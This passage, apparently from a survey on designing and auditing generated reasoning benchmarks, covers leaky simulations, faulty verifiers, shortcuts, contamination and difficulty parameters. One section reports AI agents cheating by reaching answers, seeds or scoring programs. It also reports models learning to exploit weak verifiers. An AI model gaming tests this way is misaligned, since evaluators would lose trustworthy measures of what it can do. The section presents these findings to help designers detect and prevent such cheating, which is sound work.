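B has all of A's variation plus its own, and C has all of B's variation plus its own, so the variances of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3. Sorting the variables by variance therefore gives the correct causal order. Regressing each variable on those before it then gives the arrows. There is no arrow from A to C, for example, because A adds nothing to the prediction of C once B is known.

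The data alone should not support so precise an answer. If the noise is normally distributed, the correlations fit three graphs equally well: A → B → C, its reverse, and one in which B causes both A and C. All three imply that A and C are unrelated once B is held fixed. Unless a method may assume something about the scale of the noise, it can justify at most this set of three, and the answer key should accept the set as correct. The order of the variances also depends on the units. If A is a length in centimetres and someone records it in millimetres, its variance rises from 1 to 100 and sorting by variance puts it last.

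Reisach and colleagues measure the leak by varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It is 1 in this example. Typical simulations draw the strength of each effect at random between 0.5 and 2, with a random sign. Two thirds of the draws are stronger than 1, which gives the affected variable a higher variance than its cause, provided no other path connects the two. In the linear systems that Reisach and colleagues simulated, varsortability averaged above 0.94. Sorting by variance and then running regressions performed as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two respected methods whose success on these simulations had seemed surprising. Both methods failed to recover the graph once the data were standardized, with every variable rescaled to a variance of 1.

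Standardizing the finished data doesn't remove every trace of the causal order. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 between A and B but 0.82 between B and C, because noise makes up a smaller part of each later variable. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) recounts a 2023 paper by Reisach and colleagues on how the share of variance that a variable's causes explain tends to rise along the causal order. A solver who doesn't know the causes can regress each variable on all the others. In the example, these regressions explain 50% of the variance in A, 75% in B and 67% in C, so ranking the variables from lowest to highest correctly puts A first but swaps B and C.

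*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) proposes rescaling each variable while generating the data, before it affects the next one. If B is rescaled to variance 1 before it enters the equation for C, both correlations are 0.71, so they are the same from either end of the chain. Another approach is to imitate a real system more closely. *Simulation-based Benchmarking for Causal Structure Learning in Gene Perturbation Experiments* (2024) presents a simulator fitted to measurements of gene activity. In its chains of ten or more genes, variance is almost no help in determining the order.

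Removing the pattern completely may not be realistic either. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* cites a comparison in which two real systems with known causes, river flow and a laboratory apparatus, lay at opposite extremes of sortability. A designer could therefore vary the strength of the pattern and report results at each level.

Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) argue in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that every benchmark favours some assumptions, whether or not its designer states them. They compared FLOP, which can only narrow a graph down to a set of equivalent graphs, with DirectLiNGAM, which uses non-normal noise to find the direction of every arrow. On random graphs with 50 variables, FLOP did better because few other graphs were equivalent to the true one, even though the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. On chains of 50 variables,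 each with 50 equivalent graphs, DirectLiNGAM did better because FLOP found the links but pointed the arrows at random.

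## Checking a generator for broken instances, shortcuts and leaks

Checking a generator before relying on any scores can catch leaks, like the variance ordering in simulated causal data, and cruder faults, such as puzzles with no solution. Even widely used software has such faults. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited two public libraries of puzzle generators, Reasoning Gym and SynLogic. They confirmed serious defects under the default settings in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 generators and in nine of SynLogic's. These counts can't be used to rank the libraries against the competing one they maintain, because they had already corrected theirs with the same procedure during development.

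### Solvable instances with correct answers

The designer should first confirm that every instance has a solution, using a solver that shares no code with the generator. In the fifteen puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 board with one empty space until they are in order. Exactly half of all starting arrangements have a solution. Enigmata, a public collection of 36 kinds of puzzle, included a test meant to reject the other half. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) found two sign errors in that test. Of 6,024 boards, 3,070 were unsolvable, about as many as random shuffling would produce without a test. A model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the points. Xu and colleagues replaced these boards with ones generated backward, by sliding tiles away from the finished position.

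If the verifier gives no credit for answering "no solution", unsolvable items count as failures, as with the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles in a well-known test of reasoning models. This fault shows up as a ceiling on scores that even the best solvers cannot pass.

A solvable instance can also have a wrong stored answer, because the generator records what it did and the solver is given only the result. One Reasoning Gym generator draws rectangles in text characters and stores the number it drew, but overlapping outlines can form additional rectangles. SynLogic has a generator for futoshiki, a number puzzle with "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells. It fills in the grid and then picks each sign at random, regardless of the numbers. With the default four signs, the stored grid obeys all of them only one time in 16.

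To catch such errors, the designer can write a separate program that recomputes the answer from the problem as the solver will see it. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) recommends adding a few expected answers worked out by hand, because answers copied from the program under test cannot reveal its mistakes.

The designer must also know whether any answers besides the planted one are correct. Xu and colleagues removed 498 training items that asked for a function matching some examples, because the examples allowed more than one answer. Reasoning Gym includes Caesar ciphers, which shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and doesn't tell the solver that number. Every shift then gives a possible message, and the solver can single one out only by assuming that the message is in English. The designer can add information until one answer remains,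 or accept every valid answer.

AI models can help find these faults. Sileo and colleagues had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer the easiest items from each generator, where a disagreement with the answer key is more likely to mean the key is wrong. A stronger model and then a person reviewed every item where the small model lost marks. *From Dead Code* suggests investigating the key whenever several independently written programs agree with each other but not with the key. The key may still be right in such cases, because similar models can misread a problem in the same way.

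### Verifiers that misjudge answers

A designer can test a verifier by submitting answers whose correct verdict is already known, starting with the stored answers. Enigmata's verifier for magic squares rejected 48.8% of the stored answers because it did not accept negative numbers. The verifiers for two path-finding puzzles never accepted the answer "no path", and the one for a lamp-placing puzzle accepted only the stored solution even when others were valid.

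The next step is to submit correct answers in unusual forms. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct mathematical answers without changing their meaning and passed them to four verifiers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For one popular library in its default configuration, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop at the end could be enough to cause one. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. Models do not produce all these forms equally often, so the rates do not directly show how many marks a model would lose. However, it is hard to compare two published scores without knowing the verifier configuration used for each.

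A verifier may also crash instead of returning a verdict. One of the four verifiers returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers but accepted all the others. A submission that crashes the verifier should get no reward, since otherwise models could gain reward by causing crashes. The designer should still count crashes separately from wrong answers.

Some formatting failures come from the model, and changing the answer format to prevent them can also change the task. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on puzzles that require drawing a path across a grid. When models had to write out the whole path at once, formatting errors caused more than half of the failures. Letting them choose one legal move at a time removed these errors and raised the accuracy of weaker models by up to 5.4 points, but lowered that of stronger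 models by up to 5.6.

Deliberately wrong submissions reveal verifiers that are too lenient. Useful ones include an empty answer, random text, the opposite label and a correct answer with one small change. On a yes-or-no question about a simulated grid of cells, Reasoning Gym's verifier gave full marks to any answer that wasn't blank, because it converted the text to a true-or-false value and Python treats any nonempty text as true, including the word "False". According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an earlier checklist reported that τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools, counted empty responses as successes.

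Testing a verifier on nearly correct answers exposes subtler faults. One of Xin's verifiers allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it rejected answers that were off by one when the correct number was below 10,000 but accepted them when it was 10,000 or more. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in 36 of 106 programming tasks, the official checks still gave full marks to the reference solution after one block of its changes was removed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a program that generates altered answers with known verdicts and runs them through both a strict and a faulty verifier.

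*Veritas* found more verifiers that were too lenient than too strict, while 24 of the 28 faults in *From Dead Code* were wrongful rejections. Part of the difference may come from how people find faults. A wrongful rejection shows up as a surprising failure, although *From Dead Code* first blamed the model in all but one case. A wrongful acceptance looks like a success, so it can go unnoticed until someone submits a wrong answer on purpose.

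A last check compares a verifier's verdicts on real submissions with a person's. For *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), one of the researchers independently judged 177 model answers, of which the verifiers had accepted 101 and rejected 76. The team traced no error to a verifier. This is reassuring, but a verifier that misjudged one answer in 100 would still pass an audit of this size about 17% of the time.

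### Simple methods that score well

Once the answers and the verifier are sound, the designer should find out how well a method can score without doing the task. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 logical formulas, 500 short and 500 long, and the solver must say whether each is satisfiable. Half of them are, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. But the answer is related to length:

| | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
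|---|---|---|
| Short formulas | 350 | 150 |
| Long formulas | 150 | 350 |

A program that only counts symbols can get 700 of the 1,000 formulas right by answering "unsatisfiable" for every long formula and "satisfiable" for every short one. A model that scored 75% would look much better than a coin flip but would beat this program by only five percentage points.

A model's accuracy on the 300 formulas where the length rule is wrong shows how much the model depends on that rule. If a model solves 40% of the formulas, regardless of length, and guesses from length on the rest, it scores 100% where the rule is right and 40% where it is wrong, or 82% overall. The designer can remove the shortcut by discarding formulas until each length has equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones. That leaves 150 of each kind at each length, 600 in all, and reduces the length rule's accuracy to 50%.

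Small classifiers can find clues that the designer did not think of. In *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning, the solver reads a paragraph and judges whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 63.2% when given only the statement, while always answering "uncertain" would score about 35%. The paper therefore re-scores language models on items where the shortcut cannot help. It also describes swapping paragraphs between items, so that a model that reasons correctly should answer "uncertain" every time.

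Some clues to the answer are inherent in the task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, generated problems that list facts and rules and ask whether a further statement follows. The statement is more likely to follow when a problem has more rules, because an extra rule can make new proofs possible but can't invalidate existing ones. The team removed this correlation by balancing the labels at each number of rules. But they argue that countless other features also help predict the answer, and that removing all these clues together would take too much computation.

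The same study shows how the fault appears in results. The team trained BERT, an early language model, on problems made by drawing the rules first and then computing the answers. On the deepest problems, it scored 95.5% on new ones from the same generator but 57.3% on ones made by choosing the answers first and then drawing rules to fit. The team also constructed weights by hand that solved every problem, so BERT could in principle have done the same. After training on both kinds, BERT scored 95.6% on the deepest problems, but 55.2% when the generator was slightly altered. As with the integration problems, testing on new items from the training generator had not revealed the failure.

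Designers can remove many clues in advance by randomising whatever should not affect the answer. *RobustLR* (2022) balances the labels within each set of rules. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses new random names in every problem and makes statements unprovable by corrupting a randomly chosen premise in their proofs. The pairs of 3-SAT formulas that differ by a single edit control for such clues even more strictly.

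A problem can also have an easier solution than the planted one. Many generators of logic problems plant a proof of five steps, for example, and label the problem "depth 5". Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, counted the steps that appear in every possible proof. In the public dataset FLD×2, problems labelled depth 5 had only about two such steps on average, and their smallest proofs had about three. The counts depend on which rules of inference the solver may use, but allowing more rules can only lower them. Juran and colleagues then built problems in which every planted step is necessary and confirmed this with a checker independent of the generator. These problems still needed balancing before training, because the deep proofs introduced a new clue to the label.

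### Practice on the same kind of puzzle

Fresh seeds prevent a model from memorising answers, but it can still practise on the same generator. Developers now use public generators for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many puzzles, a verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring approaches more likely. *TRON* (2026) lists Reasoning Gym, SynLogic and Enigmata among the collections used this way, and *RLVE* (2025) presents 400 more environments built for such training. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these a company has used.

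Training on solved examples can raise scores quickly, even without reinforcement learning. Sileo and colleagues took a small model with 360 million parameters and mixed solved examples from one Reasoning Gym task at a time into its training. After 300 training steps, it scored at least 90% on six of 95 tasks, including graph colouring and propositional logic, but still scored 5% or less on 45 tasks.

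Some of the benefit carries over to other kinds of puzzle. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on several tasks from one category, then tested it on another task from that category. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic and from 0% to 3.3% in games. Each test had only 50 problems, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

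Training on one category also affected others. Practice on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores from 23.8% to 52.9%, while practice on algebra lowered scores on ARC, a set of pattern puzzles, from 6.5% to 4.2%. Practice on generated mathematics raised the same model's score on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, from 48.5% to 58.2%, but a similar-sized Llama model gained only 1.1 points.

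Whether practice invalidates a test depends on what the test is meant to show. A model that learned logic-grid puzzles by solving them can still be tested on whether it can solve them. But if the puzzles are meant to measure reasoning in general, the model's score will probably overstate how well it reasons on other tasks.

Srivastava and colleagues claim only that BeyondBench protects against memorising exact instances, and they count learning a general strategy as genuine learning. They report more than 10¹⁵ possible instances per task and calculate that a training set of nearly 10¹² instances would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a given test item.

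However, the number of instances can be misleading because many may share an answer. One of the tasks is to place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another, with n from 4 to 12. Without extra constraints, a model needs to remember only nine arrangements, one for each board size. Constraints can rule some arrangements out, but the nine boards have only 18,104 solutions in total.

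New instances can also reuse parts of training instances. Enigmata assembled its crosswords from a pool of clues, and 84.8% of the clue-answer pairs in the evaluation puzzles also appeared in the training puzzles. Xu and colleagues removed the crosswords, along with 13,664 duplicate training items from the whole collection.

A designer can check whether a model has practised a public puzzle by inventing a new kind of puzzle that is about as hard for people and conventional solvers. A model that does much better on the public puzzle has probably practised it. Testing the model on larger instances of the public puzzle is a weaker check, because it shows whether the skill extends to larger puzzles but not whether the model can handle an unfamiliar kind. For example, *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains models on Reasoning Gym's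 zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house, and tests them on puzzles with one more characteristic than any in training.

### Public and private generators

Keeping a generator private prevents developers from training models directly on its tasks, but outsiders can't check it. Sileo et al. and Xu et al. could find so many faults because the code was public, and a private generator may have just as many. Other researchers also can't repeat the test on a new model or find out what changing a setting does.

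Designers can get some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing the generator but keeping the test seeds secret until the test is over, because anyone with the generator and the seeds can produce the test and its answers. *ArgGYM* (2026) uses one generator for a fixed set of instances and for fresh ones. Secret seeds don't prevent practice with the published generator, so a designer concerned about this should also hold back some kinds of puzzle, have an independent reviewer inspect the code for those puzzles, and publish it when they go out of use.

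A seed reproduces an instance only if the program stays the same, and fixing a bug may change what each seed produces. Sileo and colleagues therefore record the generator's version and a fingerprint of its behaviour with every experiment. Private puzzles with outside review seem worth the loss of openness for ranking commercial models whose training data is secret. A public generator is better for experiments on a model whose training data the researcher controls.

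### Agents that reach the answer or the scorer

An agent that can run programs may earn full marks without solving the task if it can access the answer, the seed or the scoring program. Evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found cheating in runs in 2026, and their results varied greatly depending on how they scored the cheating.

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its score is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the examiner leaves those 20 tasks out. The 70% overstates what the agent has shown it can do. The 50% may understate its ability, because it might have solved some of the 20 honestly. The 62.5% is a fair estimate only if those tasks were no harder than the rest, which is doubtful if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck. If the examiner publishes the number of cheating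 runs, readers can work out all three figures.

Designers can reduce cheating by keeping the answers, seeds and scorer on a separate machine that the agent cannot access. Planted tasks also make some cheating detectable, because the designer often knows the best score an honest agent can expect. For example, if a known share of the test labels were made wrong at random, a score above the share of correct labels suggests cheating. Designers can also include a few items with no solution. If one is marked as solved, either the agent cheated or the verifier is broken.

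*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) proposes a check for tasks in which a model must state a rule. The examiner tests the submitted rule on a logically equivalent version of the task, where a genuine rule still works but one that exploits a weakness in the verifier may fail. The paper warns that training on imperfect verifiers can reward such shortcuts, so a model trained this way may also use them on a new test. Examiners should therefore read a sample of successful runs as well as failed ones.

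## Choosing difficulty parameters that predict failure

Once a generator produces sound items, the designer has to decide which of its settings to vary. The usual candidates change different things:

| Parameter | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much the solver must read and keep track of | Houses in a logic-grid puzzle |
| Dependent steps | How many results rest on earlier ones | Relations in "Amber's parent's friend" |
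| Branching | How many options are open at each step | Links leaving a point in a network |
| Irrelevant clues | How much the solver must recognise as useless | A remark about snails among the clues |
| Noise | How far the solver can trust each observation | Share of wrong labels |
| Solver cost | How much searching a conventional program does | Conflicts a SAT solver meets |
| Wording | The form of the problem but not its content | Clauses presented as a menu |

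Raising some of these settings may make a task easier instead of harder. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 sets of molecules and asked whether all the molecules in a set had the same chemical formula. Average accuracy rose from 56% with five molecules per set to 71% with 50.

### Parameters that rise together

Adding a house to a logic-grid puzzle also adds clues to read and deductions to make, so a drop in accuracy on larger puzzles has several possible causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a designer makes 200 easy puzzles with two dependent steps and no irrelevant clues, and 200 hard ones with six steps and ten irrelevant clues. A model solves 176 of the easy puzzles and 54 of the hard ones. The extra steps may have caused the whole drop, or the irrelevant clues may have, and no analysis of these 400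 results can decide between them. The designer needs two more groups of 200, each of which changes only one setting:

| | No irrelevant clues | Ten irrelevant clues |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 176 solved (88%) | 146 solved (73%) |
| Six steps | 100 solved (50%) | 54 solved (27%) |

Each row now shows the effect of the clues with the steps held fixed, and each column shows the effect of the steps.

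Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) used a larger design of this kind in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*. Their questions concern six people and their relationships, such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Amber?" They varied the number of relations, the grammar ("Amber's parent's friend" or "the friend of the parent of Amber"), whether people were identified by names or arbitrary letters, and whether the answer was the person or a formula such as friend(parent(amber)). Each of five models answered 1,280 questions, 40 for each of the 32 combinations. Average accuracy fell from 93.0% with two relations to 82.4% with five, and from 95.1% with names to 79.7% with letters. The grammar had no consistent effect.

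Without this kind of separation, a benchmark can look harder than it is. NLGraph, an older test in which a model must find a path through a network, grades its problems by the number of points in the network. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures lookahead, the number of rounds of outward search a solver needs before it can tell which first step is right. The networks in NLGraph's hard category have at least 26 points but so many links that the average lookahead is below about 1.8. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 99% of these problems and DeepSeek R1 solved 96%, but these results are weak evidence about how the models search because the problems require so little lookahead.

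A designer who works with existing items often can't vary the parameters separately, but can measure how closely they move together. The variance inflation factor of a parameter is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variation that the other parameters predict. At a factor of 10, the others predict 90% of it, and the estimate of its effect is about three times as uncertain as it would be if the parameters were unrelated. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, started with 63 features of software problems and repeatedly removed the one with the highest factor until every factor was below 10, which left 54. Removing a feature makes the estimates more stable, but it doesn't show that the feature had no effect. If text length and number of steps are nearly the same variable in the data, the estimate for whichever one remains will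 include the effects of both.

### Adding up the features of an item

To turn such results into predictions, a designer can use a model from psychological testing. In the version that Georg Rasch published in 1960, which Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, apply to AI agents, each solver has an ability θ and each item a difficulty β. The probability of success depends only on the difference:

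P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Rasch's model estimates a separate difficulty for each item, so it can't say anything about an item that nobody has tried. Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model, from 1973, replaces β with a weighted sum of the item's features:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …).

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73% and about 2 at 88%. Each x is the value of a feature, and each w is the amount by which one more unit of that feature lowers the log-odds. Educational testers have long modelled difficulty from features such as syntax and readability because trying out questions on real candidates is expensive, as *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

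In the invented data, the log-odds are about 2 and 1 in the top row and 0 and −1 in the bottom row. Adding ten irrelevant clues lowers the log-odds by 1 in both rows, so each clue has a weight of 0.1. Adding four steps lowers them by 2, so each step has a weight of 0.5. For the easiest group, 2 = θ − 2 × 0.5, so the ability θ is 3.

The two original groups alone would have given only the equation 4w₁ + 10w₂ = 3, which has infinitely many solutions. For puzzles with six steps and no irrelevant clues, the model predicts a score of 27% if all the added difficulty comes from the steps, and 88% if it all comes from the clues. The invented solver scored 50% on these puzzles.

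The designer can now predict the solver's accuracy at untested settings. For four steps and five irrelevant clues, the log-odds are 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, or 62%. For eight steps and five clues, they are 3 − 4 − 0.5 = −1.5, or 18%. To check these predictions, the designer generates 200 new puzzles at each setting and doesn't use them to fit the formula. Suppose the solver gets 119 of the four-step puzzles right, compared with the predicted 124. Chance and the uncertainty in the weights would typically move this count by about eight, so the prediction holds. On the eight-step puzzles, it gets 15 right instead of the predicted 36, a shortfall of nearly three times the typical error. The formula therefore works between the tested settings but not beyond them, perhaps because each extra step lowers the log-odds more than the last.

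Measuring losses in log-odds instead of percentage points also changes which models look robust. When the number of relations rose from two to five, GPT-4.1's accuracy on Evelo and colleagues' questions fell by 5 percentage points and Llama 3.3's by 20, and they describe GPT-4.1 as the most robust of the five models. But near 100% accuracy, the same drop in log-odds is a smaller drop in percentage points. In log-odds, GPT-4.1 fell by about 1.4 and Llama 3.3 by about 1.2. Two of the other three models fell by similar amounts, as they would if all four had different abilities but the same difficulty weights. The GPT-4.1 figure is rough because the model made only about six errors on the 320 questions with two relations.

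Fischer's model assumes the weights are the same for every solver. Evelo and colleagues found a clear exception when they tested people. Writing the formula was harder for people than naming the person (71.1% against 82.8%), but much easier for language models (95.0% against 79.8%). Because the weight of this feature changes sign between the two groups, the feature can't measure difficulty for both.

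The formula also lets accuracy fall to zero, which is wrong when solvers can guess. Rameshkumar and colleagues asked models for the next step in a proof. As the lookahead grew, accuracy settled near one half with two options and near one quarter with four. If a guess succeeds with probability g, the usual correction is to replace P with g + (1 − g)P. Without this correction, the weight for branching would partly measure how easy the answer is to guess.

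### An experiment with solver cost

Solver effort is an attractive parameter because a program can measure it for each instance before any model is tested. In random 3-SAT, however, solver effort rises and falls with clause density around the phase transition, so a model whose performance depends only on density may seem to be affected by solver effort. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, built formulas with nearly the same density but different solver effort.

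The formulas describe a network in which every link is a true/false variable. The number of true links must be odd at some points and even at the others. Each true link is counted at two points, so the counts always add up to an even number. If the count must be odd at an odd number of points, the total would have to be odd, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

How long a solver takes to find the contradiction depends on the shape of the network. A solver can work through a ladder, which has two rails joined by rungs, from one end to the other, with few links between the finished part and the rest. In an expander, every large group of points has many links to the points outside it. For the kind of reasoning that standard SAT solvers use, the shortest proofs grow exponentially on expanders but only polynomially on ladders, even though both kinds of formula have about 2.6 clauses per variable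 and no clause longer than three literals.

Verma measured how hard the formulas were to solve by counting the conflicts that the solver Glucose encountered. With about 12 variables, the expander formulas caused 3.3 times as many conflicts on average as the ladder formulas, and with about 60 variables, 51 times as many. The larger expander formulas were also harder for five other solvers. Three language models then judged whether formulas were satisfiable, using the same 243 instances: 60 of each network type, 60 satisfiable random formulas, 60 unsatisfiable high-density random formulas, and three pigeonhole formulas. A pigeonhole formula encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing, which is impossible but requires an exponentially long proof to refute. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

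| Formulas | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expander (costly) | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Ladder (cheap) | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random, unsatisfiable (cheapest) | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Pigeonhole (costly) | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Random, satisfiable | 92 | 100 | 38 |

Solver effort did not predict failure. If it had, all three models would have done better on ladders, which take less solver effort, than on expanders. Llama 3.3 did better on ladders by 20 points and Mistral by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32, for an average difference of +1.7. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, the models were right slightly more often on those that took more solver effort, with a correlation of 0.15. Density was no better a predictor, since Llama 3.3 did better on the dense random formulas than on the expanders, while the other two models did much worse.

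The ratio of 51 is for formulas larger than those used to test the models. Verma tested the models on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because the models' accuracy is close to zero on larger ones. In that range, the average cost ratio was between about 3 and 10, so the experiment is a much weaker test of whether cost matters.

The models also only had to give a verdict, not an assignment or proof. Every expander and ladder formula is unsatisfiable, so a model's score on them is how often it answered "unsatisfiable". These scores were all between 18% and 53%, no better than a coin flip. Llama 4 called every random formula satisfiable, whether or not it was. The differences between the network types may therefore reflect how the formulas look to models that can't solve either kind. To test whether the amount of computation a solver needs predicts a model's failure, a designer needs a model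 that solves some of the formulas by correct reasoning. GPT-5, which solved most of Zhang and colleagues' pairs of 25-variable formulas, would be a better candidate.

Another of Verma's tests shows how much the way a formula is written can affect accuracy. He took five pigeonhole formulas, with three to seven holes, and made 15 copies of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and the literals within them. These changes preserve the logic and the length of the shortest proof. Llama 3.3 was right on all five originals but on only 6.7% of the copies. Llama 4 was wrong on all five originals and on nearly all the copies.

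Llama 3.3 may have recognised the pigeonhole problem from its usual layout, which appears in many textbooks. Verma checked this with satisfiable formulas that look like pigeonhole formulas. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 18.8% of them unsatisfiable, against 2.1% of random formulas of the same size and density. The resemblance sometimes led to errors, but far too rarely to explain the whole drop. A designer can run the same kind of test on any generator by renaming and reordering elements whose names and order should not affect the answer. If scores change a lot, the presentation is a difficulty parameter, even if the designer did not intend it to be.

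The accuracy comparison included no leading reasoning model. Verma excluded GPT-OSS-120B because it returned no verdict on 78% of the formulas. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model from NVIDIA, was tested separately to see whether models write more when a formula requires more work from a solver. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, its median answer was longer on ladders (9,998 tokens) than on expanders (8,385), even though expanders require more work from a solver. With twice the limit and larger formulas, the order reversed, but the difference was not significant. On the unsatisfiable random formulas, which were the easiest for Glucose, all 28 attempts that produced a verdict reached the 16,384-token limit. Proving in text that a formula has no solution evidently takes many tokens even when a solver needs only a few dozen conflicts.

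### Steps, relations and red herrings

The number of dependent steps has predicted failure better. Rameshkumar and colleagues generated networks with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and with 2, 4, 8 or 16 links leaving the start, and asked models for the whole path. Accuracy collapsed for every model they tested, including R1, o3-mini and GPT-4o. The reasoning models collapsed later than the others, at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, and adding links at the start made models collapse at smaller lookaheads. When the same networks were written as if-then sentences and the models had to give only the next step of a proof, R1 and o3 began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64.

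Lookahead rises with the length of the list of links, so either could cause the drop. A control with simple chains, where each point leads to only one other, helps to separate them. The models did better on chains but still failed on long ones. When the links were listed in the order of travel, however, all the models were nearly perfect on lists of the same length. The failures on chains therefore come from having to find each next link in a shuffled list, not from length alone. R1's reasoning on the branching networks fits this explanation. In 15 of 20 cases where it wrongly reported that no path existed, it had overlooked a link in the list. Lookahead predicted failure at least partly because more lookahead meant more chances to overlook a link.

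*RELIC* (2025) asked models to decide whether a string of symbols obeys a given grammar, and varied the number of grammar rules and the length of the string. In a regression, each had a highly significant effect on performance. With close to 500 rules, every model was at or below chance. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), the number of instructions a text must obey at once predicted failure across 15 models. Failures on different instructions were mostly unrelated, except where two instructions depended on the same thing, such as the number of sentences. Two such instructions add less difficulty than two independent ones.

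*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* proposes relational complexity, a measure from cognitive psychology, as a difficulty parameter that should work across subjects. It is the smallest number of independently varying things that a solver must hold in mind at once to take a step of reasoning. In one task, the model fills the gap in a grid of numbers. If every number in a row is the previous one plus a constant, the complexity is 2 however large the grid is, and accuracy still reached 91% on 30 × 30 grids. If each row contains the same numbers in a different order, the study sets the complexity to the length of the row. On 30 × 30 grids of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 12%, the rate for guessing among eight options.

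Keeping the size fixed rules out the amount of text as the cause, but the complexity values are debatable. The study gives the molecule task a complexity of only 2 because a solver can compare one molecule at a time with a running result. By the same reasoning, filling the gap in the reordered row would also have a complexity of 2, because a solver can take the numbers from a complete row one at a time and check which is missing. The measure then wouldn't predict the models' failure on that task.

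A biology task in the same study gives firmer evidence. The models saw an evolutionary tree and a set of genetic sequences, and had to name the species in which a similar pattern had arisen independently. Accuracy fell from 35% with four such species to 1% with 25. In a regression on five parameters, the number of species to name had the largest unique share of the explainable variation for every model, from 24% for Claude to 44% for GPT-5.2. The next best parameter accounted for 6% to 17%. The number of species to name was almost unrelated to the other parameters (variance inflation factor 1.17). However, an answer counted only if it named the exact set, and a longer list offers more chances for a mistake even if each species is no harder to find.

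Irrelevant clues have a smaller effect. In *MultiZebraLogic*, Bruun and Smart (2025) generated logic-grid puzzles and added red herrings, such as the statement that a resident knows that snails are molluscs. On puzzles with four people and five attributes each, five red herrings lowered o3-mini's accuracy by 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 7. Averaged over all puzzle sizes, five red herrings lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points, and one lowered it by 0.9. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by about 2 points on average with five.

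The red herrings may reduce the log-odds of a correct answer equally at every puzzle size, even though the drop in accuracy shows mainly in large puzzles. On the four-person puzzles, accuracy fell from about 57% to 42%, a drop of 0.6 in log-odds. The same drop in log-odds on puzzles that o3-mini solves 98% of the time would lower its accuracy by less than two points, which a test of 100 puzzles could not detect.

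The model o3-mini solved 42% of Bruun and Smart's puzzles with red herrings, compared with 88% of the large puzzles in an earlier benchmark, ZebraLogic. Removing the red herrings recovers only about 15 of those 46 points, so red herrings cannot fully explain the difference, although Bruun and Smart say they can. The rest must come from other differences between the two generators, perhaps the additional types of clue. Bruun and Smart also found no significant effect of theme or language, but with 100 puzzles per version, their test could reliably detect only differences of 14 points or more, so smaller effects remain possible.

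### Predicting difficulty from a task's description

The parameters above belong to particular generators, but *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates any task on the same set of scales. The resulting collection, ADeLe, has 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), each item has 18 ratings of the knowledge and thinking it demands, from 0 for a negligible demand to 5 and above. The 2025 study reports that a predictor trained on these ratings, plus one for how hard the answer is to guess, forecasts success well, even on new tasks and benchmarks.

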